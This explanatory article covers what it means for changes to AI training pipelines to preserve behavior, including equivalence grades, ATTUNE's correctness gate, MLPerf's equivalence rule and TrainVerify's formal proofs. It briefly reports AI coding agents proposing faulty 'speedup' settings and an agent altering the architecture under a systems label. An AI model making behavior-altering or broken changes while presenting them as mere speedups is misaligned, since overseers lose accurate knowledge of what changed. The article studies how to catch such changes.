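# Behavior-preserving and behavior-altering changes to AI training pipelines

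## What does it mean for a change to preserve behavior?

A training pipeline is everything that turns data and code into a trained AI model: the data preparation, the model definition, the objective, the optimizer that adjusts the model toward that objective, and the software and hardware that run it all. Some changes to a pipeline are behavior-preserving, such as those that only make the same computation run faster. For example, a new kernel (a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a GPU) may return the same numbers in half the time. Other changes, such as a different mix of training text, are behavior-altering because they affect what the model learns. The two kinds of change call for very different evidence, because an engineer can compare two kernels directly but can see the effect of new text only after training a model on it. Both labels depend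 on what counts as "the same", which has several meanings in this field.

### One batch, one step

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues published every part of the training run they describe in *OPEN-1B* (2026), so it makes a convenient example. The company Gensyn trained a language model with 1.61 billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training adjusts) on 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that software splits text into.

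The pipeline starts by preparing the data. It draws documents from collections of web pages, code and mathematics, converts them to tokens, joins them end to end with a separator, and slices the result into windows of 4,097 tokens. For most of the run, a batch consisted of 1,152 windows. Each window includes an extra token because the model is trained to predict the next token. The first 4,096 tokens are the input, and the last 4,096 are the answers.

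In the forward pass, each window goes through the model's 24 layers, which output, at every position, a probability for each of 128,256 possible next tokens. The loss condenses these into one number. Its main term is the average of −log p over all positions, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. The backward pass then computes the gradient g, which gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed. Finally the optimizer, here a standard one called AdamW, updates the weights. It keeps two running averages per weight, m for the gradient and v for its square:

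m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g

v ← 0.95 v + 0.05 g²

w ← w − η ( m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) + 0.1 w )

Here w is the weight, η is the learning rate, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the hats mark a correction for the early steps, needed because both averages start at zero. The last term pulls most of the weights slightly toward zero. This cycle repeats for each batch, and training OPEN-1B took 80,957 cycles.

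What passes from one cycle to the next is the training state: the weights, the optimizer's averages and a few counters. With s(t) for the state before step t and b(t) for the batch, a training step is

s(t+1) = U( s(t), b(t) )

The step map U contains the model definition, loss, optimizer, learning-rate schedule and every kernel involved. Data preparation supplies each batch b. A change to the pipeline can therefore replace U with another function U′, replace the batches, or do both.

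If U′ returns the same output as U for every state and batch, and the starting state and the batches are unchanged, then the final model is unchanged too. The two runs agree at step 0, and if they agree at step t, the same function applied to the same inputs makes them agree at step t+1. We therefore only need to show that U and U′ agree on a single step, for every state and batch, to know that the runs agree over all 80,957 steps. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (Mehta, 2026) uses this induction to prove that training spread over many devices can match training on one. The proof assumes that operations give identical results on identical inputs, that all devices begin with the same state, and that every device finishes a step before any device starts the next.

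### What the code computes and what the model does

"Behavior" can mean the behavior of the training code, which is the function U, or that of the trained model, including the answers it gives, the mistakes it makes, and the requests it refuses. People switch between these meanings, which causes a lot of confusion.

The computation determines the model once the data and the random seed (the number from which software derives all its random draws) are fixed. In OPEN-1B, one seed, 42, sets the initial weights and the order of the documents. Each random value depends only on the seed and a position, not on how many machines share the work. The run stopped and restarted several times. Its engineers checked the restarts by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints of the training state, on steps they had run both before and after a restart.

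However, similar-looking models or loss curves do not establish that U stayed the same. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to validate training. Across three training frameworks and five models, the system found 61 problems, of which 32 were silent, meaning that the run continued without an error and the loss kept falling. A falling loss means that the model is fitting the tokens it receives, but those may be the wrong tokens.

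### Four grades of sameness

The strictest form of behavior preservation is **bitwise equality**, where two computations return identical bits. When a run resumes from a checkpoint, Wen and colleagues require the loaded state to match the state at the moment of saving, bit for bit. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism, which means identical bits every time on the same machine, from reproducibility, which means identical bits on different hardware. Many frameworks offer a deterministic mode. Reproducibility slows training considerably, and OPEN-1B trained about five times slower than an optimized version of the same recipe.

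**Equality in exact arithmetic** means that two computations would agree if numbers had unlimited precision. In OPEN-1B, 48 GPUs each process 24 of the 1,152 windows in a batch. Each GPU averages the gradient over its windows, and the cluster then averages the 48 results. Because the shares are equal, this equals the average over the whole batch in exact arithmetic. On a real machine the last digits may differ, because computers round after each addition and splitting the batch changes the order of the additions. Mehta adopts this grade, calling it "semantic equivalence" and defining it as the same sequence of parameter updates up to floating-point differences from the order of summation.

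**Equality in distribution** applies where the computation involves chance. It requires each possible output to keep the same probability, though individual samples may differ. In reinforcement learning, language models learn from text they generate, and generating it takes much of the time. Speculative decoding speeds this up. A small draft model proposes a token x from its distribution q, and the large model, with distribution p, accepts the token with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). After a rejection, the system draws a replacement from the distribution proportional to max(0, p − q). Token x is therefore produced by acceptance with probability min(p(x), q(x)) and by replacement with probability max(0, p(x) − q(x)). These add up to p(x), the probability x would have without the draft model.

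In *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a model with 8 billion parameters. In one setting, the average training step fell from 151.2 to 107.5 seconds, and accuracy followed nearly the same curve during training. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), the report on a scientific AI model, gives a 1.7-times speedup for its whole reinforcement learning pipeline. But the guarantee depends on doing the replacement draw correctly, and some similar methods omit it. *EfficientRollout* (2026) classes one of them, Spec-RL, as lossy because it reuses text from earlier passes over the data and does not sample from the corrected distribution after a rejection.

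The weakest grade is an **equal score on a quality target**, such as the same accuracy on a benchmark before and after the change. This standard is common and often sensible for deciding whether to ship something, but meeting it does not mean that behavior was preserved. Two models that each answer 90 percent of a 1,000-question test correctly may fail on entirely different questions, so that one is right and the other wrong on 200 of them.

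Models trained with different random seeds can have similar accuracy and still give different answers to individual questions. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten runs at each of five model sizes, changing only the seeds that set the initial weights and the composition of the batches. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, with two outlier runs. Agreement on individual answers was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a four-option test with answers spread evenly over the options, two runs with that kappa would choose the same option about 62 percent of the time.

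These were small models, with at most 410 million parameters, and better models should agree more. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical diagnosis, cites a result that independently trained models disagree with each other about as often as they make errors. By that rule, two models with 95 percent accuracy would still disagree on about one patient in twenty. People in industry call such differences churn, and *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that churn without any gain in accuracy can disrupt the systems built around an earlier model.

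Equality in distribution counts as preservation because it constrains every property at once, measured or not, whereas an equal score constrains only one number. Models that are equal in distribution can still act differently, as the PolyPythias models do, which came from one recipe with different seeds. But the probabilities stay the same. If a new sampler leaves them all intact, for example, a rare failure that nobody has thought to test for is exactly as likely as before. A new mix of training text could leave a score unchanged and still double the chance of that failure.

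### Refactoring, and the trouble with systems that learn

In software engineering, refactoring means changing a program's structure while keeping its behavior. Opdyke's doctoral thesis, *Refactoring Object-Oriented Frameworks* (1992), gave a definition of preserved behavior that later work still builds on. Given the same inputs, the program must produce the same outputs before and after the change. Opdyke imagines a circle drawn around the affected parts of the program. Anything inside the circle may change, as long as nothing looks different from outside.

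Opdyke attached preconditions to each refactoring, and one example shows why. A class inherits a function F1 and also defines its own function F2. If a programmer renames F2 to F1, the program still compiles, but a call that used to reach the inherited function now reaches the renamed one. No tool reports an error, and the behavior has probably changed. The silent problems at Amazon are the same kind of error on a larger scale.

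Whether a change preserves behavior also depends on what an observer outside the changed code may look at. Opdyke excluded programs that depend on how objects are laid out in memory, since moving a variable could change what such a program does. *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* (2026) counts more things as observable: outputs, exceptions, externally visible state, and even timing. A definition for training pipelines has to leave out timing, because the purpose of a faster kernel is to shorten running time.

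The idea proved awkward to apply to machine learning. Jia, Raja and Khatchadourian, who presented the *ReLESS* framework at a 2024 workshop, give two main reasons. A learning system's behavior appears only when the system runs on data, not in its source code, and the learning process is iterative and partly random. There is also no predetermined correct answer to check the result against. They therefore separate equivalence of the learning algorithm from equivalence of the trained model, and they count a transformation as valid if the loss of accuracy stays within some threshold. Their own trial shows that meeting a threshold on one dataset implies little about another. On a dataset of handwritten digits, the refactored model scored 0.9490 against 0.9491 for the original, but on the much larger ImageNet, accuracy fell from 0.7948 to below 0.5.

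The same researchers later looked for a natural threshold in practice. *An Empirical Framework for Evaluating Semantic Preservation Using Hugging Face* (Jia, Raja and Khatchadourian, 2025) tracks the documented scores of 536 models from a public repository across versions. Most changes in accuracy fell within ±0.15, which the researchers interpret as semantic preservation. That range seems much too generous, since a model whose accuracy dropped from 80 to 65 percent would pass. They also rely on confidence intervals that include zero, but the interval for the 24 text-classification models runs from −0.05 to +0.15, which does not rule out a substantial shift. To their credit, they call stable metrics a proxy and warn that an average can hide changes for particular groups of users.

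Most of the difficulty goes away if we require preservation at the level of U. A training step is an ordinary program that takes a state and a batch and returns a new state. The old implementation can serve as the reference, so we don't need to know the correct output in advance. We can handle randomness either by treating the random draws as another input, as OPEN-1B does, or by proving that their distribution is unchanged. But a new dataset or objective still can't be called a refactoring just because it leads to a similar score.

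### Strong verification

To strongly verify a change is to guarantee, without running the full training, that it meets a fixed and complete standard on all admissible inputs. Each part of this definition rules out something that people commonly accept as proof.

A *fixed and complete standard* specifies in advance the correct output for everything a computation produces. A benchmark score is a fixed standard but a very incomplete one. Wen and colleagues set a fixed and complete standard for each stage: processed data must match the official format exactly, a resumed state must match bitwise, and an optimizer update must match exactly or within rounding bounds. They have no such standard yet for a whole run, so they check only that it followed its recipe and trained stably to the end.

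*All admissible inputs* means every state and batch that the recipe could present to the changed code, including sequence lengths and values that no one has tested. No number of tests can cover them all. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends describing a passed test as evidence of tested behavior rather than of universal equivalence. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between two tools for distributed training. TTrace provides empirical evidence by comparing intermediate values from an actual run with those of a reference. TrainVerify starts from a specification, an exact statement of what the model must compute, and proves that a plan for splitting the work is mathematically equivalent to it.

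One reason to judge a change *without running the full training* is the compute a full run takes. OPEN-1B, a small model by current standards, occupied 48 GPUs for 29.5 days. Another is that the decision to adopt a change has to be made before the run. Anyone can replay a step of OPEN-1B and confirm, bit for bit, that it happened as declared. This is a very strong check, but it is possible only after the run and covers only the states and batches that occurred in it.

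The calculation for speculative decoding meets all three conditions. Its standard is the distribution p, it holds for any p and q, and it takes a few lines of algebra. However, it is a proof about the algorithm, so a mistake in coding the replacement draw could still change the output distribution.

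## Which changes preserve behavior and which do not?

An engineer can classify a change by asking which part of the step map U or the data supply it affects, and whether it would alter the result if arithmetic were exact. The table applies this test to eleven common changes. Nearly every row has an exception, so a change's name is not enough to classify it.

| Change | Usual class | Reason | Exception |
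|---|---|---|---|
| Fused kernel (merges several operations into one GPU program) | Preserving | Same formula with fewer trips to memory | A kernel with a bug, or one whose rounding flips a yes-or-no choice inside the model |
| Compiler pass | Preserving | The rewritten program computes the same formula | Options that permit approximate functions or lower precision |
| Parallel layout (the split of work across devices) | Preserving | The devices together compute the same sums | Wrong weights when the devices combine their averages |
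| Activation recomputation | Preserving | The backward pass recomputes intermediate values instead of reading stored ones | Random draws that come out differently the second time |
| Sequence packing (several short texts in one row) | Preserving under conditions | Removes padding, from which the model learns nothing | Texts that influence their neighbors' predictions, or tokens whose weight in the loss changes |
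| Number format | Altering | Rounds values more coarsely or more finely throughout | Copying stored values into a wider format loses nothing |
| Asynchronous updates | Altering | Applies gradients from outdated weights | Sending gradients during other work preserves behavior if the update waits for all of them |
| Optimizer | Altering | Turns the same gradient into a different update | A faster program for the same formula is a kernel change |
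| Data mixture | Altering | Supplies different batches | Loading the same batches faster |
| Architecture | Altering | Computes different predictions from different weights | Storing one weight matrix in two pieces |
| Objective | Altering | Produces a different gradient | Rearranging the same loss formula |

Asynchronous updates can change the weights that training produces. Suppose a model has one weight w, the loss is w²/2 (so the gradient is w), and the learning rate is 0.5. Starting from w = 1, ordinary training gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. If each gradient arrives one step late, the three steps give 0.5, 0 and −0.25. Mehta assumes no such delays in the proof for distributed training.

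### Averaging the averages

When a batch doesn't fit in a GPU's memory, engineers split it into micro-batches, add up their gradients and update the weights once at the end. This method, called gradient accumulation, should give the same update as processing the whole batch at once, but whether it does depends on how the code computes the average.

Suppose that one micro-batch has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0, and another has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 1.0. The mean over all tokens is

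(10 × 2.0 + 90 × 1.0) / 100 = 1.1

But code that averages the two means gets (2.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.5, and the gradient has the same error. Each token should have a weight of 1/100. Instead, each token in the short micro-batch has a weight of 1/20 and each token in the long one has a weight of 1/180. This silently changes the objective, because a token counts nine times as much if it lands in the short micro-batch.

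OPEN-1B avoids this problem because all its windows have the same length. The problem arises more easily in later training on conversations, which vary in length. MLCommons, the industry consortium that runs the MLPerf speed benchmarks, addresses it in *Contributing*, its guide for people who write reference implementations. The guide requires experiments to verify that gradient accumulation closely matches training on large batches.

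Weighting by token count fixes the ordinary loss, but some losses have no such fix. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network called a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. An extra loss term penalizes overloading some of the experts. A common version multiplies each expert's share of the tokens by its average routing probability, then sums the products over all experts. Suppose there are two experts, and the router sends all of text A to one and all of text B to the other, each with probability 1. If the texts are in separate micro-batches, the load in each is unbalanced and the sum is 1. If they share a micro-batch, the load is even and the sum is 0.5. Changing the micro-batch size therefore changes the objective.

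### ATTUNE's three classes

*ATTUNE* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that automates this kind of sorting. In it, an AI coding agent speeds up existing training recipes. The agent looks for what is slowing a run down, changes one setting or a linked group of settings, and measures the result. On nine of Amazon's production jobs, the tuned recipes processed 1.7 times as many tokens per GPU on average, and 3.9 times in the best case. The agent may try any setting the training software offers, including ones that alter what the model learns, so a correctness gate outside the agent checks its proposals.

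Before a run starts, the gate compares the proposed settings with those of the original recipe. It uses the values that the software will actually apply, because one option can silently change others. It then looks up each difference in a registry that the agent cannot edit:

- A **known invalid** change alters the data, batch, optimizer, schedule, loss, routing of tokens to experts, or precision format, or it triggers a known bug. The gate refuses it. The registry lists 182 such settings.
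- A **known valid** change alters only how the same computation runs. Examples are a different parallel layout, a different way of filling micro-batches, or a fused kernel that has passed its own test. The gate lets it through.
- An **unknown** change is anything else. The gate lets it run, applies a check to its loss, and lists it in a report for a person to review.

The test for a fused kernel or similar swap runs the old code, the new code and a 32-bit reference on identical inputs. The new code passes if it sends tokens to the same experts and its error is at most about twice that of the old code. The registry also has model-specific rules. For example, it forbids putting more rows in a micro-batch on two mixture-of-experts models, because that would change the load-balancing loss.

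Fan and colleagues give two examples of options that seem to affect only speed. One is the expert capacity factor, which limits how many tokens each expert accepts. Suppose 1,000 tokens go to ten experts, one expert per token. With a factor of 1, each expert accepts at most 100 tokens. If the router assigns 160 tokens to one expert, that expert doesn't process 60 of them. The limit speeds up the work by making it more even, but it also changes what the model computes for those 60 tokens.

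The other is a flag named `--grad-reduce-in-bf16`. As its name suggests, it makes GPUs exchange gradients in BF16, a 16-bit number format, which halves the data sent compared with the 32-bit format FP32. But it also stops gradients from being accumulated in FP32. BF16 keeps only about two or three significant digits, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, and a running total of ones gets stuck there. An agent that read only the flag's name would classify it as a communication setting, so ATTUNE's instructions tell the agent to read the code behind a flag before using it.

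### What gets past the gate

After running a new recipe, ATTUNE compares the loss at the first training step with that of the original recipe, and rejects the new recipe if the two differ by more than 5 percent. Both runs start with the same weights and batch, and the software computes this loss before the first update, so a legitimate change can shift it only through rounding. Fan and colleagues tested this check on runs for which they already knew the right verdict.

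| Runs | Shift in first-step loss | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate changes and repeats | At most 1.98% | 460 of 460 |
| Faulty settings | From almost nothing to 768% | 29 of 29 |
| Bugs in the forward pass | 151% to 872% | 5 of 5 |
| Bugs in the loss mask, gradients or load balancing | At most 2.0% | 0 of 9 |

The perfect score on faulty settings is less impressive than it looks, because the gate recognizes them by looking them up in a registry. Nineteen of the 29 faulty settings divided a model's layers unevenly across GPUs, which loaded some layers with another layer's weights. The agents had proposed these settings in earlier experiments, and the researchers added the bug to the registry only afterwards. In one experiment, the fastest recipe the agent found had this bug. Searching for speed carries this risk because a program that skips or garbles part of its work may run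 faster.

Without the registry, the loss check would still have caught those 19 cases and the capacity factor, which moved the loss by 7.6 percent. It would have missed the other nine faulty settings. A learning rate ten times too high shifted the first-step loss by 0.02 percent, the BF16 flag by 0.04 percent, and a switch away from averaging the loss over all tokens by 0.5 percent. The registry catches most of the faults that are hard to detect, but it can only contain faults that somebody has already found.

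The check also misses bugs in how gradients are turned into an update, because the first loss is computed before the first update. For example, it missed a bug that skipped combining some of the gradients across GPUs, and another that added certain gradients instead of averaging them. Fan and colleagues consider such bugs less of a concern for ATTUNE because its agent changes settings, not code, but a setting can also activate faulty code. One combination of parallel settings left the first-step loss almost unchanged and sent training off course after the first update.

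A stricter check is hard to build. Legitimate changes moved the size of the first gradient by −68 to +907 percent, so no threshold on it separates good runs from bad ones. Comparing whole loss curves is also unreliable because they vary from run to run. When Fan and colleagues applied a standard test of this kind to 702 pairings of runs of one unchanged recipe, it rejected 151. They chose a check that almost never rejects a correct speedup, accepting that subtle faults will pass. They also recommend a full training run before using a tuned recipe in production.

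They did follow one tuned recipe for 1,000 steps. Over the last hundred, its loss differed from the original's by 0.89 percent on average, while two runs of the tuned recipe differed from each other by 0.93 percent. That is good evidence for this recipe, but weak evidence of the gate's reliability on others.

A test that continues past the first update can detect more faults. *RSIBench-Infra* (2026), a benchmark for agents that speed up training and inference systems, checks its gates with two deliberately faulty runs, one that never updates the weights and one with the wrong learning rate. But the gates test only local numerical behavior on a fixed workload. Wen and colleagues note that some faults appear only with the full model or after many steps, so they also run the full recipe for 100 steps on each of three kinds of data.

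### MLPerf's equivalence rule

Hardware companies need to classify changes too when they compare training speeds, because a shortcut that harms the model can make a system look faster. MLPerf Training therefore measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a set quality. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes its two divisions. In the closed division, companies may rewrite the reference implementation, but the model and training operations must stay mathematically equivalent to it. This requirement covers the model, its initial weights, the optimizer and its schedule, and the processing and order of the data. In the open division, companies may change the architecture and the training method but must keep the dataset and the quality measure. *MLPerf HPC* (2021) adopted similar divisions for scientific models on supercomputers.

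Mathematical equivalence is easy to misjudge. Mattson and colleagues point out that popular software implements momentum, an optimizer's running sum of past gradients, in two ways. With learning rate η, gradient g and a constant α, the framework Caffe uses

m ← αm + ηg, then w ← w − m

while PyTorch and TensorFlow use

m ← αm + g, then w ← w − ηm

The Caffe and PyTorch momentum updates give identical weights as long as the learning rate η stays constant. Suppose the momentum coefficient α is 0.9, the gradient is always 1, and training has settled into steps of size 1.0 with η at 0.1. If η drops to 0.01, Caffe's next step is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.01 = 0.91, because Caffe carries over the previous step. PyTorch carries over the accumulated gradient, which is 10 here, and multiplies by the new η afterward, so its next step is 0.01 × (0.9 × 10 + 1) = 0.1. Most recipes lower the learning rate during training,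 so these are two different optimizers. Mattson and colleagues say the difference is often tiny but can hinder training with large batches.

The closed division also permits some changes that alter behavior. Companies may choose the batch size, since systems of different sizes need different ones, and may adjust the learning rate to match. MLCommons reports that the reference implementation for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model needed an average of 161,587 training samples to reach its target with a batch size of 16, and 345,907 with a batch size of 128.

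MLPerf backs up the rule with a statistical check. For each task, contributors train the reference with at least three batch sizes and many random seeds, and record how much training it takes to reach the target. MLCommons calls these results reference convergence points. A checker then tests whether a company's entry reached the target with suspiciously little training compared with these points. Dell's *MLPerf Training introduction* describes the reference as a lower bound that a valid entry must not go below. An entry that needs much less data than the reference with the same settings is probably computing something different.

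A log posted by psyhtest in *Llama3.1-8B converges faster than the RCPs* shows a system failing a check because it converged in too few samples. In 20 reference runs with a batch size of 32, the model needed 215,040 samples on average. The checker allowed a speedup of at most 1.042 times, which put the minimum at 206,333 samples, but the tested system needed only 180,576. The proposed remedies were to slow the system's learning by adjusting the learning rate and its warm-up, or to produce new reference runs, so the mismatch could lie in either the entry or the reference. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* describes a correction for some results that converged in fewer passes over the data than the reference, which scales them to the expected number of passes.

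This check tests only one number, and only in one direction. An entry that learns more slowly than the reference passes, because slower learning already worsens its time. An entry also passes if it reaches the target at the usual speed but produces a model that differs in a way the target doesn't measure.

MLPerf and ATTUNE differ most clearly on number formats. ATTUNE forbids changing the format, while MLPerf's rules for one earlier round preapproved formats down to four bits, according to Dell, and relied on the quality target to expose any damage. That damage can take a long time to appear. Mattson and colleagues cite experiments in which the error curves for different formats separated only after tens of passes over the data. The damage also depends on the model. In its 2026 MLPerf entries, AMD trained one Llama model entirely in a 4-bit format, but had to switch another to an 8-bit format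 partway through to recover its progress.

ATTUNE's classification makes more sense for our purposes. Any two number formats agree in exact arithmetic, because it has no rounding, so by that standard even storing every weight in one bit would preserve behavior. Equality in exact arithmetic is a useful standard only if each operation is at least as precise as before.

### Changing the run or changing how the model learns

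Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) divide changes differently in *AI4AI-Bench*. They gave AI agents ten research codebases, each with its own training algorithm or other method for producing a model, and four hours to improve each one. They then sorted the agents' changes into two groups, using a language model to read the code.

Changes to how the run goes include adjusting the training length, checkpoint frequency, amount of trainable capacity, or hyperparameters such as the learning rate and batch size, and choosing a different checkpoint to keep. Changes to how the model learns include altering the loss function, source of supervision, update rule or data. Chi and colleagues classify changes to kernels, parallelism and communication separately, as systems changes.

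Chi and colleagues could classify the changes in 263 submissions. Of these, 141 changed only how training is run, and 122 changed how the model learns. On a scale where the original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1.0, the submissions that changed how the model learns averaged 0.226 and the others averaged 0.126. Chi and colleagues caution that stronger agents attempted changes to learning more often, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the changes.

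This division suits their question, which is whether an agent can invent a better algorithm or only tune an existing one. But changes to "how the run goes" can still alter behavior. A new learning rate changes every update, and added capacity gives the model new weights. Saving more often is harmless, but Chi and colleagues group it with training for longer, which produces a different final model. Only their systems changes roughly match the behavior-preserving kind.

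Even a change labeled "systems" may not preserve behavior. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) assigned agents to specialties such as data, architecture and systems. In one task, the agents had to train the best small language model they could in a fixed time. The systems agent found that attention, the operation through which a model relates tokens to one another, was slow. To speed it up, the agent changed the architecture, replacing a mix of short-range and long-range attention layers with only long-range layers, which could use a faster kernel.

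Later agents used the time saved to train on more tokens, and the score rose. The same can happen with a perfectly equivalent speedup. A faster kernel does not change the final model if the recipe specifies a number of steps, but it does if the recipe specifies a number of hours, because more steps fit in that time.

### Enlarging a network without changing its output

Engineers sometimes enlarge a partly trained network so that it can learn more without starting again. They can do this so that its output stays exactly the same at that moment. The smallest example is a network with one hidden unit, which turns an input x into

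y = v × max(0, ux)

with trainable weights u and v. To enlarge it, we replace the unit with two copies that both have the incoming weight u, and give each copy half of the outgoing weight, v/2. For every input, the two halves add up to the old output. This is a complete proof that the enlarged network makes the same predictions.

But the next training step changes the two networks' outputs by different amounts. Let x, u and v all be 1, so that both networks output 1, and let the correct answer be 2. With the loss (y − 2)²/2 and a learning rate of 0.1, plain gradient descent raises both weights of the original network to 1.1, so the network's output becomes 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. In the enlarged network, each outgoing weight rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and each incoming weight from 1 to 1.05, so the output becomes 2 × 0.6 × 1.05 = 1.26.

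The exact copies also receive identical gradients, so they would stay identical, and the extra unit would not let the network express anything new. Engineers can prevent this by adding a little random noise, which slightly changes the output. Alternatively, they can add a new unit with random incoming weights and an outgoing weight of zero. This unit has no effect on the output at first, but its outgoing weight generally moves away from zero at the first update.

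Enlarging a network initially preserves the function the model computes, but changes the function U that trains it. U now takes a state with more weights, so the step-by-step argument that two runs stay equal no longer applies. ATTUNE's loss check would not detect this change because it compares losses before the first update. An engineer can still prove that the enlargement was done correctly, which rules out a sudden loss of ability from a copying mistake, but this proof doesn't show whether the larger network will learn better.

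## How can a change be proved equivalent before use?

Engineers can prove a behavior-preserving change correct even though nobody can define a good model exactly, because the old program serves as the specification. The new program only has to return the same output as the old one for every state and batch. By induction over training steps, a proof about a single step covers a whole run before it starts.

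Some proofs hold only under certain conditions. For example, a kernel may be correct only for matrices whose sides are multiples of 16. The induction then also has to show that every step of the run meets the condition. This is easy for matrix sizes, which the recipe fixes in advance, but much harder for a condition such as "no value overflows", because the values depend on how training goes.

The same reasoning works inside a step, which is a long chain of operations. If an engineer replaces one operation with another that returns the same output for every input, the rest of the chain receives exactly what it received before. An engineer who swaps one kernel therefore only has to prove that the new kernel is equivalent to the old one.

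### A product split across two devices

Suppose part of a model computes x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ from inputs x and weights w. With x = (1, 2) and w = (3, 4), the result is 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. To share the work, an engineer puts x₁ and w₁ on device A, and x₂ and w₂ on device B. Device A computes 3 and device B computes 8. An operation called all-reduce then adds these partial results and gives both devices the total, 11.

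If the programmer forgets the all-reduce, A continues with 3 and B with 8. Nothing crashes, because the next operation takes one number and still gets one.

A symbolic check finds this error without choosing any numbers. It treats the inputs and weights as unknowns and works out the formula that each device computes. A program called an SMT solver then searches for values at which this formula differs from the reference. With the all-reduce, device A holds x₁w₁ + x₂w₂, which is the reference formula. No such values exist, which proves the split correct for all inputs. Without the all-reduce, device A holds only x₁w₁. The formulas then differ by x₂w₂, and the solver returns values that make this difference nonzero, such as x₂ = w₂ = 1.

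Errors in splitting work are common. Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *TrainVerify*, counted 79 in the change logs and issue trackers of three training frameworks. Of these, 26 involved communication between devices, as a missing all-reduce does.

### Proving a plan for 8,192 GPUs

TrainVerify applies this kind of check to the whole plan for distributing a training step. This is difficult because a large language model has hundreds of billions of weights, while the example has two. The system works in five steps.

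1. **Extract two graphs.** Developers first write the model as if for a single device with unlimited power. TrainVerify represents this version and the distributed version as data-flow graphs, in which the nodes are operations and the edges are tensors (arrays of numbers). Ordinary frameworks often record only the forward pass. TrainVerify adds the backward pass, the optimizer step and metrics such as the size of the gradient, because a proof about the forward pass alone would say nothing about learning.

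2. **Replace numbers with symbols.** Every entry of a tensor becomes an unknown real number, and every operation becomes its mathematical formula.

3. **Record the lineage.** Lineage states how each tensor in the original graph relates to its pieces in the distributed one. The pieces may be slices to join end to end, partial results to add up, or full copies. In the small example, 3 and 8 are partial results before the all-reduce, and the two 11s are copies after it. This gives "equal" an exact meaning even where no single device holds the whole tensor.

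4. **Shrink the tensors.** Every entry of a matrix product comes from the same formula, a row times a column, so checking millions of entries would be repetitive. TrainVerify reduces each dimension as far as it can without removing anything that matters. The dimension that a matrix product sums over can't shrink to 1, for example, because then there would be no addition left to check.

5. **Solve in stages.** Even a shrunken model is too deep for a solver to handle in one formula. TrainVerify cuts both graphs at tensors with known lineage. For each stage, it assumes that the inputs match and proves that the outputs match. The stages can run in parallel, and the plan passes only if all of them succeed. This is the induction over training steps again, with the stages of one step in place of the steps of a run.

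Shrinking the tensors is the step that most needs justification. Lu and colleagues prove that equivalence at the small size carries over to the full size, but their proof relies on operations treating all entries in the same regular way. Most transformer operations do this, but the few exceptions, such as looking up the vector for a token or picking the highest-scoring experts, need special handling.

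The reward is that the proof takes no longer for larger tensors. Its cost depends mainly on the number of layers and on how many pieces the plan cuts the model into. Lu and colleagues verified these plans on machines with 48 processor cores:

| Model | GPUs in the plan | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 512 | 0.5 hours |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 512 | 7.5 hours |
| Llama 3, 405 billion | 8,192 | 47 hours |
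| DeepSeek-V3, 16 billion | 128 | 0.5 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3, 236 billion | 512 | 3.5 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 2,048 | 31 hours |

Two days is short compared with a training run that occupies thousands of GPUs for weeks, though it is a long wait for someone who wants to try several layouts in an afternoon.

TrainVerify also caught all 14 real bugs that Lu and colleagues recreated, each in under a minute on a small plan. They inserted these bugs into their own framework, nnScaler, or directly into its plans, so the result shows that TrainVerify detects such bugs in plans it can read. It can't yet read plans from frameworks such as Megatron-LM, which define the split in ordinary code without producing a graph.

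The system also found new errors in nnScaler. In one, the plan split a text into two parts but didn't split the table of positions to match, so the second part received the positions of the first, as if it were the start of a text. A model with this error would still train, and its loss would probably still fall.

### What a verified plan leaves open

TrainVerify proves that the plan is right, but not that the software and hardware carry it out correctly. Lu and colleagues leave out the kernels, the communication libraries and the runtime that schedules them. They also leave out memory buffer management, so the proof would miss a bug that updates only some of the buffers in the last step. They reduce the optimizer to a local update, so a full proof that U′ = U would need a separate argument about the optimizer's averages.

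nnScaler also produces the single-device graph, so if it misread the model's code in the same way for both graphs, they would agree and the error would go unnoticed.

Users can also waive strict equivalence. Some large mixture-of-experts models reduce communication by sending tokens only to experts on certain machines. Users can set TrainVerify to ignore that restriction and check the plan as if every expert were available. The plan then passes even though the real run computes something else, so anyone who relies on the result needs to know that the restriction was ignored.

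Finally, the symbols stand for real numbers with unlimited precision. The BF16 flag that ATTUNE forbids, for example, would leave TrainVerify's formulas unchanged. A separate check must therefore confirm that no operation has become less precise.

### Equality saturation

Using a solver to compare two mostly identical graphs takes more computation than necessary. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents Scalify, a system that instead uses a lighter method called equality saturation.

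Equality saturation starts from a list of rewrite rules, each of which pairs two equal forms of an expression. For example, one rule regroups (a × 2) / 2 as a × (2 / 2), another turns 2 / 2 into 1, and a third turns a × 1 into a. An ordinary optimizer replaces each form with the next, so an early rewrite can keep it from reaching a simpler form. Equality saturation keeps every form in an e-graph, a structure that groups equal expressions together, and applies the rules until they produce nothing new.

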